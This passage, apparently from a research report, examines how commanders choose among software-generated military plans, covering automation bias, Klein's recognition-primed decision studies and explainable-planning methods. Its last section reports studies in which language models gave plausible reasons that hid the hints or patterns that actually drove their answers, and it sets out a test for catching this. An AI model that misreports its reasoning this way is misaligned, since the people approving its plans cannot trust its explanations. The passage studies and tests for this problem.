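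The usual contrasting case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The investigation supports only part of that account, because Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner. The crew had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left.

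Fogarty's investigation suggested that stress, fixation and unconscious distortion of data played a major part. The crew misread their displays because they expected an attack, which is different from considering a machine's advice and rejecting it. Closer attention to Aegis would probably have helped them. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot operators had relied on their system less, or had been able to call someone with a better view of the sky.

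### From a single recommendation to a menu

Most of these experiments test one recommendation about a question with a known answer. For example, an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so researchers can count how often bad advice misleads people. Plans have no such answer. Judges can check whether a plan is feasible, but they may disagree about whether it is the best, and nobody can observe how the plans a commander did not carry out would have gone. Neither the cadets' 8.3% nor the 67% in Holbrook's online experiment is therefore an estimate of how often commanders would accept a poor plan.

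The experiments support the modest conclusion that people rely on software more when they are unsure of their own answer and cannot check the machine's. A commander with three complex plans and little time is often in that position, and may therefore be confined to the options the software offers. The Israeli results suggest that high stakes can reduce this reliance, so officers will not necessarily accept options merely because a machine generated them.

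Even a commander who shows neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion can end up with a poor plan. Suppose a commander is perfectly calibrated, so that plans the commander gives a 50% chance of success succeed half the time. The software offers three plans for capturing a bridge, with 50%, 45% and 40% chances of success, and has discarded a fourth with a 70% chance. All four have similar expected losses. The commander estimates the three displayed chances correctly and picks the best plan shown. This involves no automation bias, since everything the software displayed was true, and no algorithm aversion, since the commander rejected no good advice. The chosen plan is still 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than the discarded one.

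Knowing the program's reliability helps only a little. Suppose the commander knows it leaves out a plan this good one time in five, and that a second request recovers the missing plan half the time. On average, asking again raises the chance of success by 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 percentage points. If the delay would lower that chance by more than 2 points, the commander should accept the first menu, even though it omits a better plan one time in five.

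The same would be true if a human staff had written the list of options. Calibration is still valuable, because a commander who overrated the program would not ask for another list even when there was plenty of time. But training officers to trust software exactly as much as it deserves can only improve how they judge the plans they see, so it cannot make up for a program that discards good ones.

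A plan missing from the menu is most like an error of omission, because the program has failed to draw attention to something important. The students in Skitka's experiments missed about 40% of unannounced events even though a gauge or map showed every one, and training did not help. A commander choosing from a menu has no other display that shows the discarded plans.

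## How experienced commanders choose without comparing options

People with long experience of a job seldom decide by comparing options. According to Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, they recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind, think of one workable action and test it mentally before acting. If the model is right, planning software that gives commanders several plans to compare relies on a method they rarely use. They might then choose less well, or treat the top plan as their first idea and ignore the rest.

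### Recognising a situation and testing one action

An expert who recognizes a situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people typically do. In the simplest case, the expert then takes the typical action. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes two harder cases. If the situation is unclear, or something unexpected happens, the expert tries to construct a story that explains the facts. If the situation is clear but the action might not work, the expert imagines carrying it out, a process called mental simulation. An expert who finds a flaw tries to repair the plan and, if that fails, considers the next most typical action. The expert chooses the first action that should work, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

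Klein gives an example from an Army brigade's planning exercise. The operations officer had to delay an enemy advance and picked a narrow stretch of road through a wood. Engineers would crater the road and mine its sides, and artillery would hit the enemy as it slowed. Colleagues objected that forward observers could not direct artillery there, and that the mines would do little good without artillery fire. Someone suggested mines scattered from the air, but these do not work among trees. The officer considered open ground only after these objections, and he chose a site there. The group never listed the possible sites or scored them.

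A commander who relies on recognition has an action ready almost from the start, while a staff that scores plans must rate them all before it has an answer. Imagining a plan in action can also show the commander how to improve it, which scoring the plan as it stands does not do.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a rescue that shows both the speed of the method and its weakness. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The fire commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could imagine the danger of turning her over. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then tried and failed to think of a simple new way to use it. His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which fastens from behind. He reached this decision in less than a minute.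 But the belt was made for firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her.

The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool. His memory had generated his options and left out a better plan without his noticing. The selection premise therefore holds for experts working alone as well as for software and staffs. Yet his choice was substantive, since he used his judgment to rule out three ideas before he settled on a fourth. A commander can exercise judgment over a single plan if he or she really tests it and is willing to reject it.

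### How often experts compare options

The rescue was one of 32 incidents that Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco collected from 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers asked for incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer's command. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then worked through a timeline, asking what else the officer could have done at each point and how he had chosen. The interviews produced 156 decision points, and at 132 of them the officer had decided in less than a minute.

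| Setting | Decisions classified | By recognition | By comparing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire officers, all incidents | 156 | 127 (81%) | 18 (12%) |
| Fire officers, pumping-station fire only | 22 | 10 (45%) | 8 (36%) |
| Student tank platoon leaders | 55 | 23 (42%) | 32 (58%) |

In the remaining fire decisions, officers had to invent a new option. The pumping-station fire burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought. They made many of their decisions in groups and eventually brought in consultants. If that fire is excluded, officers made 87% of the fire decisions by recognition. Even experts compare options more often when they do not recognise the situation, although the group discussion and extra time may also have encouraged comparison in this case.

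Klein and colleagues had a category in their coding scheme for choosing among options that someone else supplied, as a commander does with a menu, but they found no examples. The study is therefore good evidence that fire officers did not work from menus, but it does not show how well they would have chosen from one.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision at all, so the interviewers had to identify the alternatives. They sometimes suggested alternatives themselves, including ones that only a novice would consider. Counting such moments as decisions raises the share made without comparison. The order of their questions favored the opposite result, since they looked first for signs of deliberate calculation and considered other explanations only when they found none. But they did not formally check whether two coders would classify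 the same decision the same way, and their report gives the number of comparisons as 18 in one place and 16 in another. An officer may also have forgotten an option he considered for two seconds a year earlier. These problems could change the 12% figure considerably, but comparison would still not be the usual method.

Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, dealt with the memory problem by observing field exercises in person. At Fort Knox, 21 new lieutenants took turns leading a tank platoon while nine instructors assessed them. One researcher rode in the student leader's tank and interviewed him soon afterwards, while another interviewed the instructor. The researchers identified 57 decision points and could classify 55. At 14 of those 55, the students compared explanations of what was happening, and at 18 they compared possible responses.

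This fits the idea that novices compare options more than experts do, but commanding tanks is different work from fighting fires. The researchers did not classify the instructors' strategies, because the instructors were not in command, so the study has no expert percentage to compare with the students' 42%. Students and instructors mentioned much the same cues, but the instructors raised 107 possibilities about what the enemy might do, while the students raised only 67. Instructors tended to think of a platoon's move and the enemy's response together. They also knew the exercises well, which must have made the enemy easier to predict.

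The Navy's evidence comes from officers who defend ships against aircraft. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) set out to identify the decisions these officers make, the strategies they use and the cues they need. Klein reports that in real incidents aboard AEGIS cruisers, commanding officers and tactical action officers compared options less than 5% of the time. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that, in task analyses, officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. Other people had written many of those tactics beforehand. An officer who recognises which prepared response fits and a fire commander who finds a new use for a ladder belt are both using recognition, but the officer relies on other people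 having already filtered the options.

Planning leaves more time than air defence, but the brigade staff who argued about the mines still made 27 decisions in five hours. Klein and his colleagues found that the staff compared options side by side in only one of them, and estimated that about 20 took less than a minute each. This count treats a decision about a minefield as equal to the choice of the main attack. A staff could settle 26 details by recognition and still compare plans for the most important decision, so how often a staff compares options is a poor guide to how commanders choose a whole course of action.

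None of these studies shows that the first idea is any good. To test that, Klein and three colleagues showed four chess positions to 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were among those 20, compared with about one in six expected from picking legal moves at random. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab later found that handball players' first ideas were usually better than their later ones. But random choice is a low standard for skilled chess players, and more than a third of their first moves were not ones the grandmasters had judged worth playing. The chess result supports relying on recognition to find a plan, but only if the expert then tests it.

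### Planning around a single course of action

John Schmitt, the former Marine who recalled how majors prepared their three options, worked with Klein to turn the model into a planning method. In their recognition planning model, the commander proposes one course of action (COA) while the staff is still analysing the mission. The staff works out the details, looks for flaws and war-games the plan against the enemy's likely moves, and can start writing orders during this work. If the commander does not recognise the situation, the staff analyses it for longer and may suggest the first plan. The method has no stage for comparing COAs, but the staff can propose a better one.

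Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, compared division-level planning groups in the Swedish Army that used a variant of this method with groups that used the army's version of the formal staff process. Recognition-based planning was about 20% faster. Its plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while the formal process tended to produce plans that followed doctrinal templates too closely. The Swedish Army adopted a variant of the method. However, nobody tested either set of plans in battle, and a bold plan can lead to heavy losses as well as success.

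In 2003, an improvised brigade staff at Fort Leavenworth tried the method during a two-week experiment and estimated that it took at least 30% less time than the usual process. The estimate is only an impression, because no second staff planned the same missions the usual way. Some participants felt that they hurried through the mission analysis to get to a plan, and anchoring on a first idea could do the most harm when the analysis is hurried. Others found that having a plan early made the analysis more useful, because they knew which facts to look for.

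Software weakens one argument for planning around a single course of action. A human staff that drafts three plans spends much of its time on two it will discard, while a program can draft all three in seconds. But the commander's time is still limited, and imagining one plan in detail for ten minutes may reveal more than looking at three for about three minutes each.

### When an expert's first idea deserves trust

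Klein and Daniel Kahneman had disagreed for decades about expert intuition, but in a joint article in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

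Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Houses burn in similar ways, an officer sees hundreds of fires, and the results appear within minutes. In one incident, a lieutenant sprayed what looked like the source of a fire at the back of a house, but the water had less effect than it should have. The house was also unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that this fire didn't match the many he remembered.

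Large-scale war is much less suited to this kind of learning. Few serving commanders have fought one, an intelligent enemy changes its methods once they become predictable, and the results of a decision may take weeks to appear. Some military work is more regular. An engineer officer who has built fifty bridges can probably tell at a glance whether a crossing will take two hours or six.

Exercises provide practice and feedback, but they can also teach the wrong patterns, so some of what a commander learns from twenty years of them may apply only to exercises. One Fort Knox instructor complained that a student had succeeded only because the opposing crews were students too, and "they constantly do what's expected". He thought a smart enemy would have defeated the student completely.

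These conditions limit how far a commander's intuition can be trusted, but they don't justify trusting software uncritically. Kahneman and Klein accepted that algorithms can do better than people where cues are weak, because algorithms apply the cues consistently. But a program has to learn which cues predict success, and if its training data come from the same exercises as the commander's experience, it may learn the same false patterns.

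### What a menu does to recognition

On one reading of this research, a menu leads experienced commanders to compare options, which they seldom do, instead of sizing up the situation, which they do well. Klein objects to ordinary staff briefings on similar grounds, because the staff do the harder job of sizing up the situation and leave the commander to pick an option. Software can go further by assessing the situation before anyone has looked at it. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who received a finished route examined the weather less closely where it mattered, as one would expect if this reading is right.

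But the fact that commanders seldom compare options doesn't mean they do it badly. Klein himself recommends comparison when people face new conditions, need the best solution rather than a workable one, or have a problem with too many interacting parts to solve by recognition. Mosaic warfare has all these features, although it also has the time pressure that favours recognition.

An Army experiment came closer than the field studies to the situation of a commander who is given options to choose from. Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, gave 14 two-officer teams a northern and a southern plan for a division's attack and asked them to choose one and justify it. Four teams worked however they liked, five followed a nine-step procedure, and five followed the same procedure with computer support. Teams using the procedure were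 instructed to compare the plans before reaching a conclusion.

Thirteen of the 14 teams reached a conclusion early. Ten teams had to score the plans, and each team's subjective scores favoured the plan it eventually chose. The two plans differed little on the objective factors, and Fallesen and colleagues suspected that teams had adjusted the subjective scores to fit their choice. Officers who appear to be comparing options may therefore be defending one they already prefer. But five teams later switched plans, so an early preference was not always final.

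Teams that followed the procedure, with or without a computer, still justified their choices significantly better than the teams left to themselves. Eight of those ten teams chose the southern plan, which a panel of experts preferred, compared with two of the other four. That difference is too small to show that the procedure led to better choices, and comparison should help most with explaining a choice. The three teams with the best justifications had all noticed that the division was short of bridging equipment, a practical obstacle to the northern plan. Fallesen and colleagues concluded that looking for reasons why a plan might fail distinguished the two plans better than adding up weighted scores. A fire commander does something similar when he imagines a rescue, but the teams did it with two plans.

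On the opposite reading, a menu hardly disturbs recognition. The commander treats the top plan as a first idea, imagines carrying it out and looks at the second plan only if the first fails. The early conclusions in Fallesen's experiment fit this reading, as do the pilots who checked only the first airport on the list when a passenger fell ill. A commander who works this way can still exercise judgment, but the order of the list then matters more than its length, because a better plan in third place may never be considered.

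A plan from a list also lacks the expectations that come with a commander's own idea. When experts think of an action, they already know from their reading of the situation what should happen next, so they notice when events go wrong. The lieutenant in the burning house could tell that the water was not working because he knew what it normally did. A commander who adopts a machine's plan has to work out these expectations separately, which is easy for a familiar attack across a familiar kind of river but much harder for a new kind of plan.

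### Plans that resemble nothing the commander knows

Mental simulation is less reliable for the deliberately unfamiliar plans that supporters of mosaic warfare want. A commander who has never seen a decoy boat, two drones and a distant artillery battery work as one unit has no memory of how that combination fails. The imagined battle may go smoothly only because the commander does not know where problems would start.

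Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the plans a program generates have a fatal flaw, and that a commander approves every plan unless they find a fatal flaw in it. If the commander finds 80% of the fatal flaws in familiar plans, about 6% of the approved plans will have one. If the commander finds only 30% of them in unfamiliar plans, about 19% will.

Experience can also lead a commander to reject a good plan because it looks wrong. Klein describes a brigade commander who chose a site for an ambush and seemed surprised that anyone would consider a subordinate's alternatives. He could explain what was wrong with each. Klein presents this as skill, and it probably was. But the same habit would work against a plan whose advantage is that no experienced officer would think of it, and the commander might find a convincing reason to dismiss it.

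Comparison suits unfamiliar plans better in principle, because the commander need not have seen anything like them. A table can show that an odd plan reaches the objective two hours sooner than a standard one, but the figures come from the program's simulation, and the commander cannot check them against experience. The crews at the pumping station dealt with a similar problem by slowing down and calling in people who knew more. A headquarters could similarly have specialists examine each unfamiliar part of a plan, or try the plan in an exercise before anyone needs it. Both take time, so an unfamiliar plan is hardest to judge when it first appears in the middle of a battle.

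### Software that supports recognition

Klein wanted computer displays that help people understand a situation and spot problems in their own plans, rather than programs that require them to enter weights and probabilities. The Navy built such a display after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Its designers decided not to filter the data heavily and to leave as many decisions as possible to the officers. The display replaced columns of numbers with pictures, including ones of the path an aircraft had followed and the range of its weapons. It also had something like a menu, which showed the planned responses to each aircraft and the best time for each.

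Morrison and colleagues tested the first version of the display with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team ran two simulated scenarios with the display and two with only its usual equipment. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early on and midway through, though not towards the end, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. These results are encouraging and show that a clearer picture of the situation helps experts. But the test was small, and the officers used all the parts of the display together, so the effect of each part is unknown. No team had a program that recommended actions, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a clearer picture helps experts more than a list of recommended actions would.

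One part of the display matched aircraft to known threats for the officers, using coloured squares to show how well an aircraft fitted each threat's pattern. The officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. They gave high ratings to the part that showed the aircraft's path and left them to recognise the pattern themselves. When the data conflicted and they had time to read, they also valued a list of the evidence for and against each assessment and the assumptions behind it.

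A program could also remind commanders of similar past battles, but the field studies suggest caution. Fire officers relied on a particular past incident in only three of 156 decisions, apparently because hundreds of fires had merged in their memories into general patterns. The lieutenants at Fort Knox recalled particular events more often, but Brezovic and colleagues found that these memories helped only about half the time. One student had seen an attack come along a certain route in an earlier exercise, so he pointed his whole platoon at that route. A program that retrieves past cases should therefore show how they differ from the present one and include some that ended differently.

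Criticism of the commander's own plan may suit experts best, because they can still use recognition to arrive at a plan, and the criticism helps them test it. The Fort Leavenworth staff had the option of running a "PreMortem", in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. They insisted on one in every round of planning and held it earlier each time. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested software that serves a similar purpose in medicine. It monitored blood-bank technologists as they identified antibodies and alerted them when they seemed to make a mistake. In 1999 the researchers reported that technologists who used the software made fewer wrong diagnoses than those who did not.

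Planning software could work the same way. The commander would sketch a plan, and the program would simulate it and search for the enemy response most likely to defeat it. The commander would not be limited to the program's options, and the program could afterwards present any unfamiliar plan it had found as a challenge to the sketch. But the program cannot detect a flaw that its model leaves out, and the commander might take the lack of warnings as approval.

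## Explaining a machine-composed plan to the person who must approve it

According to the opacity premise, a commander choosing among machine-generated options cannot work out what the program discarded or why. Explanations seem the obvious remedy, and Clark and colleagues wanted the mosaic software to provide them. However, most methods of explaining plans deal with a plan that is already on the screen, and a commander can understand that plan fully without learning which options were left out.

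A plan is also harder to explain than a classification. A program that labels a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher can highlight the part of the image that most affected the label, and an officer can check it. No single part of a kill chain can be highlighted in this way, because the choices depend on one another. The program may choose a rocket battery because a drone can supply it with fresh positions, and choose the drone because its bid gave an arrival time of four minutes. It may rank this pair above others because a simulator estimated a better chance of success. To explain the choice of battery, the program has to explain the drone, the bid, the simulator and the rejected plans. If the drone's bid was out of date, the reason for choosing the battery no longer holds.

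### Links, landmarks and "why not?" questions

A causal link connects a step that creates a condition to a later step that needs it. For example, the drone flies over the launcher so that the battery has a position to aim at. An officer who wonders what the drone is for can follow the link to the strike. The link shows that the drone has a purpose in this plan, but not that a drone is necessary, since a satellite might do the job as well.

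A landmark is something that every workable plan must include at some point. Suppose all three plans on a menu cross a river. If the crossing is a landmark, the commander isn't missing an alternative, since no workable plan could avoid it. If the program left out other routes because they scored lower, the commander may want to see one of them. The causal links in the three plans would look the same in both cases.

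People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 11 began with "why", and about 90% were contrastive, meaning that the person asked why the plan did one thing rather than another.

Krarup and colleagues answer a user's questions about a plan by generating a second plan to compare with it. Their program turns the question into a constraint, such as "use the satellite", and adds it to the original problem. The same planner solves the new problem, and the user sees both plans side by side with the differences in colour. The user can then add another constraint. A 2026 review, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, describes the same method.

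Answering a question usually takes little computing time. Krarup and colleagues put 840 randomly generated questions to a planner, and the median delay was under four seconds on every problem they tested. In 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for nearly all the problems. Running out of time does not prove that no plan exists, so a commander should not read "no plan found" as "impossible".

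Some of the random questions led to better plans than the original. On one problem about moving and stacking crates, adding a constraint cut the plan's duration by a third, probably because it steered the planner away from an unpromising line of search. A "why not?" question can therefore expose a weak plan even when the person asking has no special insight.

### One kill chain and one question

A notional example shows what such an answer contains. Suppose a drone and a satellite can each find a missile launcher, and a rocket battery and a jet can each attack it. The program takes one point off the percentage chance of success for every minute the strike takes:

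score = chance of success (%) − minutes to strike

| Sensor and shooter | Chance of success | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, rockets | 80% | 10 | 70 |
| Drone, jet | 90% | 25 | 65 |
| Satellite, jet | 85% | 30 | 55 |
| Satellite, rockets | 40% | 15 | 25 |

The satellite is a poor match for rockets because it passes over only once, and the target launcher may move before the rockets land. The jet can find the launcher again with its own camera.

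The program shows the commander a plan that uses the drone and the rockets. The commander asks, "Why the drone and not the satellite?" The program plans again with the satellite and pairs it with the jet. Unlike a description of the drone's strengths, the second plan shows the commander that changing the sensor also means changing the shooter, and that the swap would gain five percentage points but add 20 minutes.

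The answer leaves out the drone and the jet, which together have the best chance of success and are also faster than the satellite and the jet. They would rank first if each minute subtracted less than two-thirds of a point from a plan's score, and such a small penalty might be justified if the launcher will stay put for an hour. The commander asked only about the sensor, so to find this pair he or she would also need to ask about the shooter or see a display of how the ranking changes with the weights.

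A hidden limit makes the answer misleading, even though every figure the commander sees is correct. Suppose a developer has ruled out any strike that takes more than 20 minutes. This removes both plans that use the jet, so the answer to the same question is now the satellite and the rockets, with a 40% chance of success. The commander sees that the satellite halves the chance of success and reasonably concludes that it is useless here, although the satellite and the jet together would have had an 85% chance.

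Krarup and colleagues' method only adds constraints to the original planning problem, so any plan that answers a question was already valid for that problem. The method will therefore never find a plan that an existing limit rules out, however many questions the commander asks.

The comparison also uses the same simulator on both sides. If the simulator ignores cloud, as one DASH-2 tool apparently did, the drone's 80% is too high in every answer. The user and the planner must share a vocabulary too. If the program drops a ship from its list after losing contact, a commander may still wonder about the ship, but the program cannot plan with it.

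### When the commander and the program believe different things

Sometimes a good plan looks wrong because the commander has a different picture of the situation. Model reconciliation tries to close that gap. As *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) sets out the problem, a plan π has the lowest possible cost in the planner's model but not in the human's:

C(π, planner's model) = lowest cost in that model

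C(π, human's model) > lowest cost in that model

The explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model, as small as possible, after which π is the best plan there too.

In the example, suppose the commander thinks the satellite can watch the launcher continuously, which would give the satellite and the rockets a 95% chance in 15 minutes and a score of 80. The program only has to explain that the satellite passes over once, and the drone and the rockets rank first again. It need not mention how far away the jet is. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes studies in which people looking at plans on a map understood such explanations and thought them necessary.

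The method depends on knowing what the commander believes. According to a survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original work assumed that the program already had this information. A later test of the method, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), acknowledges that people's mental models are hard to acquire. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the usual version treats the person as perfectly rational, though it has still produced useful explanations in many scenarios. A program could learn some of what a commander believes from the commander's questions.

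A more serious difficulty is that the commander may be right. If a second satellite became available this morning and nobody has updated the database, the program will "correct" the commander's true belief. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) contrasts model reconciliation with methods that change the system's model instead. A headquarters needs both, so the software should display the disagreement and let the commander decide whether to revise the program's model or their own. Other disagreements are about how to weigh outcomes, and a commander who thinks a minute is worth half a point has made no mistake for the program to correct.

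### Explaining what the menu leaves out

A commander approving a plan needs to know why it should work and what losses and resources it will involve. To judge the whole menu of options, the commander needs to know which kinds of plan are missing and why, and only this information addresses the opacity premise. A plan may be missing because a unit was out of contact, because the plan broke a hard limit or scored too low, or because the generator never produced it.

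A program that keeps records could summarise them briefly. For a package with 90 possible kill chains, it might report that it dropped 30 because units were out of contact, 40 because of the 20-minute limit and 17 because of their scores, leaving three. It could also show the smallest change that would bring back a strong plan. In the example, raising the limit from 20 to 25 minutes would bring back the plan that uses the drone and the jet, which has a 90% chance of success. A commander can judge in a few seconds whether a 20-minute limit makes sense, without looking at the 40 plans it removed.

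The closest existing method explains conflicts between goals. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a program that finds sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, but where dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. It also finds the smallest sets of goals the user could give up to resolve every conflict. A military program might find that no plan can destroy the launcher before dawn, keep the bridge standing and use no crewed aircraft. That answer covers every plan the program could build, so it explains why a whole class of plans is missing, whereas a "why not?" question produces one alternative at a time. It does not explain the absence of plans that broke no limit but scored low.

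Even these explanations need filtering. Fouilhé and colleagues had people plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, and that small problem contained 224 conflicts and 313 ways to resolve them. Nobody can read all of those in a few minutes, so the software has to shortlist what it explains as well as the options it offers.

In a pilot study, users often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had a language model suggest some. Users of this version chose 62% of their questions from the suggestions. If commanders did the same, the software would influence which omissions they discovered.

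In the main experiment, 131 members of the public had 15 minutes to fit the most valuable activities into the afternoon. About half could question the program in ordinary language, and the rest chose from a fixed list of questions. The groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. But people who could use ordinary language rated the explanations significantly more helpful. Both groups received explanations because an earlier study had found that people did better with this kind of explanation than with none.

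### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, ten volunteers who saw coloured comparisons of plans were more satisfied than ten who saw the plans without them. The researchers did not test whether either group could spot a bad plan. The volunteers with the comparisons also spent an average of 24 minutes on a single plan, which few headquarters could spare in a battle.

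*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurately people made decisions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%.

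That flat average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer either way. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A COA display could similarly show the best argument for the runner-up when two plans score almost the same.

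An experiment about food comes closer to the problem of missing options. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements and explained them. For about a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so that ingredient was in the photograph but not on the list.

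| Help received | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals where the AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation, with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing, in the last row, means designs that push people to think at the moment of decision. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to get it. These designs more than tripled the share of people who caught the omission, with no loss of overall accuracy, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Participants also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a headquarters that chose software by popularity might reject the safer version.

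The explanations in this experiment accurately compared the flavour and carbohydrate content of the replacement ingredients they covered, but they could not reveal that the AI had overlooked the rice. Likewise, a sound explanation of three plans cannot show the person approving them that the machine missed a fourth.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it. Across five studies, 731 people picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit, and the path went through a wall whenever that exit was wrong.

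The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them takes almost as much effort as solving the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people check more when more is at stake.

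For a course-of-action display, this favours explanations that an officer can check at a glance. The officer can see on a map whether a route crosses a river where there is no bridge, while a paragraph about acceptable risk may take as long to assess as the plan itself. But a plan can be free of errors and still be worse than a discarded one, whereas every wrong path in the maze experiments contained a visible error.

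More explanation is not always better either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones, and their readers reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, full explanations left people less confident in the program than no explanation did. The paper treats this as a risk of deploying explanations, and long ones may well confuse people. But people should be less confident if the program has made a mistake, so researchers also need to measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

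### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposes dropping the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that software should help people test their own hypotheses by giving them evidence for and against each one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how strongly each clue supports a hypothesis. In its standard form, this weight of evidence is:

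weight = ln [P(clue if the hypothesis is true) / P(clue if it is false)]

Suppose a commander suspects that the enemy has a reserve behind a hill. A drone would detect engine heat 80% of the time if the reserve were there and 20% of the time if not, so detecting heat has a weight of ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Radio silence is 30% likely with a reserve there and 60% likely without one, so its weight is ln(30/60), or about −0.7. If the clues are independent, their weights add up to about 0.7, which doubles the odds that the reserve is there. The commander can see both clues and decide whether the silence might be deliberate.

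Le and colleagues compared this design with one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. People using the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right.

In planning, the approach would let the commander propose any plan and get the case for and against it, so the menu would limit the choice less. But it takes time, and it cannot help with a plan that neither the commander nor the program has thought of. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when people have to make decisions at scale, and an air battle manager with 20 problems an hour is probably in that position.

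### Reasons written by a language model

A program that searches through plans and scores them can base its explanations on a record of what it did. If it dropped a plan because of a time limit, the log will contain that reason. A language model that writes a plan can also write reasons for it, as COA-GPT does. But those reasons are more text from the same model, and they may not be faithful, which is researchers' term for explanations that accurately describe how a model arrived at its output.

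*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer. Its prompts contained examples whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) put hints about the answer in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, so a headquarters would need to test the one it uses.

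A planning staff could run a similar test. If the prompt mentions that the commander prefers a northern attack, and the model recommends one and lists the terrain as the reason, the staff can delete the preference and run the model several more times. If the model now usually recommends a southern attack, the terrain was not the whole reason. The staff can also change a fact listed as a reason, such as the strength of a bridge, and see whether the plan changes.

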